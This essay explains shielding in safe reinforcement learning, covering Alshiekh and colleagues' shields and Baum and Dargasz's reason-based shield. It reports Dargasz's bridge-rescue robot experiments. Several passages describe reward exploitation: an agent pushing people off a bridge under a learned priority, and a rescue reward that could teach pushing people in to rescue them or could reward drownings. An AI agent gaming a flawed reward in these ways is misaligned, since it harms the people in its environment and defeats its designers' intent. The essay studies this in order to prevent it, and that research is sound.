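A moral reward leaves forbidden actions available to the agent, so a large enough gain can still make one of them the best choice. A shield removes those actions before the agent acts, and the reward then only has to describe the task.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed the method for rules such as never jumping a red light. Suppose the medicine robot can enter the private room, take the corridor or wait. At each step:

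1. The shield lists the available actions and works out what each could lead to.
2. It removes every action that could lead to a violation, here entering the room.
3. The robot takes the remaining action with the highest estimated return. The corridor returns 5.90 and waiting returns 0, so it takes the corridor.

The robot chooses the action a that maximises Q(s, a) among the permitted actions in state s. If the goal reward rises from 10 to a million, the short route returns 900,000 and the corridor 590,490, but the robot still takes the corridor because the short route isn't permitted. There is no penalty to set, so the threshold of 3.10 no longer matters.

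Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a shield that comes after the agent, checks the action it chooses and replaces any unsafe one. The normative supervisor can also work this way, by blocking the actions it would otherwise penalise. Either kind of shield can operate during training, so the robot doesn't have to walk in on a resident to learn that the room is off limits.

A shield can also have its own memory. With the two housing applicants, it could record the decision for the first and block the opposite decision for the second. This would enforce equal treatment even though the reward depends only on the current state and action.

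### What a shield needs

A shield has to look further ahead than the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The shield therefore has to keep the car out of every state from which a fall is unavoidable. It can find these states by working backwards from the fall, marking each state in which every action could lead to a state already marked.

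The same method can enforce a duty with a deadline. If the patient must have the medicine within eight steps and the corridor takes six, the shield lets the robot wait for two steps and then blocks waiting.

Blocking forbidden actions requires a model of what actions lead to. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything that could happen. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers a model while the agent is running, for use when none is available in advance.

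A strict shield can be too cautious, however. If the corridor carries a 1% risk of straying into the private room, the shield blocks it as well, and the robot waits forever, as it did under strict priority. The designer can let the shield allow actions with a risk of up to 2%. A limit on expected violations could let the robot take the short route some of the time, but this shield still blocks that route every time because it checks each action separately.

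The 2% limit rules out a certain violation whatever the reward, but the robot still chooses among permitted routes by task reward, so it can repeatedly take a small risk for a small gain. If another permitted route takes five steps and has a 1.9% risk, it returns about 6.56 before allowing for the risk, so the robot prefers it to the corridor. Over 50 trips, the chance of at least one intrusion is then 62%.

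A shield also needs a rule for states with no permissible action. If a trolley blocks the corridor close to the deadline, the shield would remove every action. The designer has to specify which violation is preferable, instead of leaving the choice to the size of the penalties.

Blocking also relies on a moral judge to decide which actions are forbidden, and the judge's mistakes are as dangerous here as they are in a reward. The task reward still favours the short route, so a robot that explores enough will find any way to take it that the judge fails to forbid.

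### Reasons and priorities on the bridge

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed a shield that derives its list of permitted actions from moral reasons. In their example, a robot has to carry a package across a river on a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a bridge square where somebody is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

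The robot has two reasons, written as rules with exceptions, a formalism that comes from the philosopher John Horty:

- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

Suppose the robot is just north of a person on the bridge, and somebody is drowning on the far side. The shield first checks which rules apply, and finds that the robot is obliged both to wait and to rescue. It then looks for an action that could begin to fulfil both obligations, but there is none, because the rescue requires moving down and waiting rules that out. If rescue has the higher priority, the shield keeps only that obligation. If neither has priority, it picks one at random so that the robot can still act.

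| Facts | Obligation | Actions the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the bridge or in the water | None | All six |
| Person on the bridge | Wait | All except moving down |
| Person drowning | Rescue | Those that begin a rescue |
| Both, in conflict, rescue has priority | Rescue | Moving down |
| Both, in conflict, no priority | One of the two, at random | All except moving down, or only moving down |

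The robot starts with no reasons and learns them from a moral judge. Suppose it waits and the judge objects, "You should have rescued that person, because they were drowning." The robot adds the rule that drowning people should be rescued, if that rule is new, and ranks it above every rule it was acting on at the time, so rescue comes first whenever they conflict. People naturally criticise one another in this form, so a judge doesn't need to know anything about rewards.

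Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research, but their update rule can produce contradictory rankings even when the judge is consistent. Suppose the judge thinks the robot should rescue people but never push anybody to do so. The robot, which at first knows only the rule about waiting, ignores a drowning person it could have reached without pushing anyone. The judge objects, and the robot ranks rescue above waiting, although the two didn't conflict. Later it pushes somebody off the bridge to reach a swimmer. The judge objects again, and the robot now also ranks waiting above rescue, so each rule outranks the other.

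Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist support it. The shield provides internal justification. Whether the robot's actions are also externally justified depends on what the judge has taught the robot.

### Building the agent

The 2024 design takes for granted a list of the actions that begin to fulfil each obligation in each state. Lisa Dargasz, one of its authors, replaced this list with trained neural networks in a 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The reasoning unit chooses the obligation, and three networks control the behaviour:

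- The **delivery network** earns a reward for reaching the destination.
- The **guard network** learns which action would push somebody off the bridge. The shield blocks any action that this network scores above 0.8.
- The **rescue network** takes over completely when the robot has to rescue somebody. It earns a reward when the last person is out of the water.

A program with fixed rules played the judge and taught the robot to put rescue first. Dargasz compared the result with an agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards, using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method. Over 1,000 test episodes on a 7 × 7 grid, they did as follows:

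| | Reason-based agent | Agent trained on weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

All 44 pushes happened in episodes where the reason-based agent had detected a conflict, so it was following the priority it had learned. The other agent learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It also learned where people would fall in and went there beforehand.

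Dargasz regards this as overfitting to one simulation. The judge didn't know how long people could stay afloat, so hurrying was a reasonable instruction. On another map, she moved the place where people fell in, and both agents did badly. The reason-based agent made 99 rescues in 396 episodes with somebody in the water, and the other made 61 in 791. The reason-based agent needed only a new rescue network, while the other needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger map, calculating that weight exceeded a two-hour limit, but the reason-based agent still worked.

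However, the reason-based agent cannot respond to probabilities. In a version where each collision had a 50% chance of pushing someone into the water, Dargasz started the agent in the dilemma 1,000 times. When people in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, it made 761 rescues and pushed somebody 456 times. When the chance was 30%, it made 413 rescues but still pushed somebody 450 times.

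The shield depended on the guard network to recognise danger. Dargasz trained an agent on a map where a person stood permanently on one of two bridges, then moved that person to the other bridge. The guard network didn't recognise the danger there, and the agent pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. Retraining the guard network stopped the pushing, but deliveries fell to 586 because the delivery network kept heading for the blocked bridge. The agent delivered every package again only after Dargasz retrained that network too.

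### The reward behind the obligation

The reasoning unit learned exactly what the judge taught, but the robot still didn't behave as the judge wanted. The judge expected it to stay off the bridge while anybody was on it, but the guard network had learned only about pushes, so the robot walked onto the bridge and right up to people. The judge also expected it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue reward depended only on emptying the water quickly, so the robot went to the nearest person, even if that was somebody it had just pushed in.

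The agent was doing what it was rewarded for, and Dargasz had written those rewards by hand, separately from the judge's rules. She had chosen the rescue reward carefully. Rewarding each rescue would probably have taught the robot to push people in so it could rescue them, though she didn't train an agent that way. Her version avoids this problem partly because training episodes ended once the water was empty. If they had continued, the robot could have got the reward again by pushing somebody in and pulling them out.

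The published formula rewards the robot when somebody was in the water and now nobody is. Drowned people disappear from the map, so taken literally, the formula also rewards the robot when the last person in the water drowns. The program probably excludes this case, because the number of recorded rescues fell when drowning became more likely.

The shield doesn't reliably catch errors in the rescue reward. The system treats whatever action the rescue network picks as the only way to fulfil the duty to rescue. If the network picks an unnecessary push, the system detects a conflict between rescuing and not pushing, and permits the push because rescue has priority. This may explain the 44 pushes, since the other agent showed that waiting a step would have been enough.

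As a remedy, Dargasz proposes learning the reward from the judge as well, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The judge would then shape both the obligation and how the robot carries it out. She hasn't tested this, and she notes that the robot might learn the judge's idea of a good rescue when a better one exists. An alternative is to derive the reward from a logical formula and refine the formula through feedback.

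The judge would also have to give a new kind of feedback. At present, it names an obligation and a reason, such as "rescue, because somebody is drowning". It sends the same message whether the robot ignored everybody or rescued two people in the wrong order. Even with better feedback, a learned reward model would still have errors that the robot could exploit.

### Penalties and shields compared

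| | Penalties and rewards | Shields and reason-based agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | A large enough gain outweighs the penalty | No gain outweighs the ban, but errors in the model can let violations through |
| Positive duties | A reward gives the agent an incentive to act | A shield can enforce a deadline, but other duties need a trained policy |
| Unforeseen cases | The agent extends what it has learned, sometimes wrongly | The agent may do anything that no rule covers, until the judge objects |
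| Giving reasons | The act had the highest expected return | The agent can cite a fact, an obligation and a priority |

Shields have the clearest advantage over rewards when enforcing prohibitions, but rewards are often better for positive duties. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields enforce only safety properties, whose violations always show up within a finite number of steps. Dargasz describes people who can't climb out of the water but are in no danger of drowning. The robot ought to pull them out eventually, but no finite delay breaks that duty, so the shield never has to stop the robot from waiting. A discounted reward makes an earlier rescue worth more, which at least gives the robot a reason to start.

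Giving the rescue network full control can also make the robot miss deliveries it could have made during a rescue. In one test, a slightly longer route to a stranded person would have let the robot deliver its package on the way. The robot took the shortest route because the rescue reward doesn't include deliveries. The agent trained on weighted rewards did the same, because its weight put ethics strictly first.

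Unforeseen cases are a problem for both approaches. The reason-based agent learns a new reason only after the judge has seen it do something wrong, so it lacks an ordinary shield's protection during training. Each correction applies to every later situation with the same morally relevant facts, but the agent can use only facts that its designers have labelled. If the labels cover only people, the agent has no reason to rescue a drowning dog, and the judge cannot teach it that reason.

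### Whether a shielded agent acts for moral reasons

In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, a person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes, or to look good, does not. They also consider "it maximized the reward" an uninformative justification for an agent's behaviour.

By this standard, the learning part of a shielded agent doesn't act for moral reasons. The medicine robot takes the corridor because it is the best action on the list. It would learn the same route if the shield blocked the private room because of the colour of its door. Without the shield, it would switch to the short route after trying it. In Dargasz's experiments, a delivery network trained without the shield kept trying to cross a bridge where somebody was standing. When she added the shield to the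 trained network, it made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. With the shield on during training, the network learned to use the other bridge, but its reward still had nothing to do with the person.

A defender can reply that the agent is the whole system, including the shield. The reason-based system waits because somebody is on the bridge and crosses when they have gone, so a morally relevant fact guides its behaviour. This reply seems right about which obligation the agent chooses, but it is less convincing about how the agent carries that obligation out. The system's theory contains a reason for going into the water, which is that somebody was drowning, but no reason for rescuing the nearest person first.

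For permissibility alone, this may not matter, since taking the corridor is permissible whatever leads the robot there. It matters more when no rule applies. A person who stays out of the room for the resident's sake will probably also avoid listening at the door, while the robot will avoid it only if the shield blocks that too.

### The numbers that remain

For a plain prohibition in a setting with a reliable model, a shield solves part of the specification problem. The designer doesn't have to decide how much medicine would justify an intrusion, and intrusions stay blocked even if the task reward is later increased. The designer still has to specify what counts as an intrusion, how much risk is acceptable and which duty has priority, and still has to write a reward for positive duties.

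Some of the old trade-offs return when the agent has to consider consequences. Dargasz suggests that the priority between the two duties could depend on the expected result. The robot would avoid pushing if the rescue was still likely enough to succeed, and otherwise it would put rescue first. In the test with a 10% chance of drowning at each step, hurrying succeeded about 76% of the time. By a rough calculation, waiting one step would reduce this to 68%. The robot would wait if the minimum acceptable chance of success were 60%, but would risk pushing somebody off the bridge if it were 70%. Dargasz argues that the judge should set such thresholds rather than the programmer, but she leaves open how the judge's feedback could do so.
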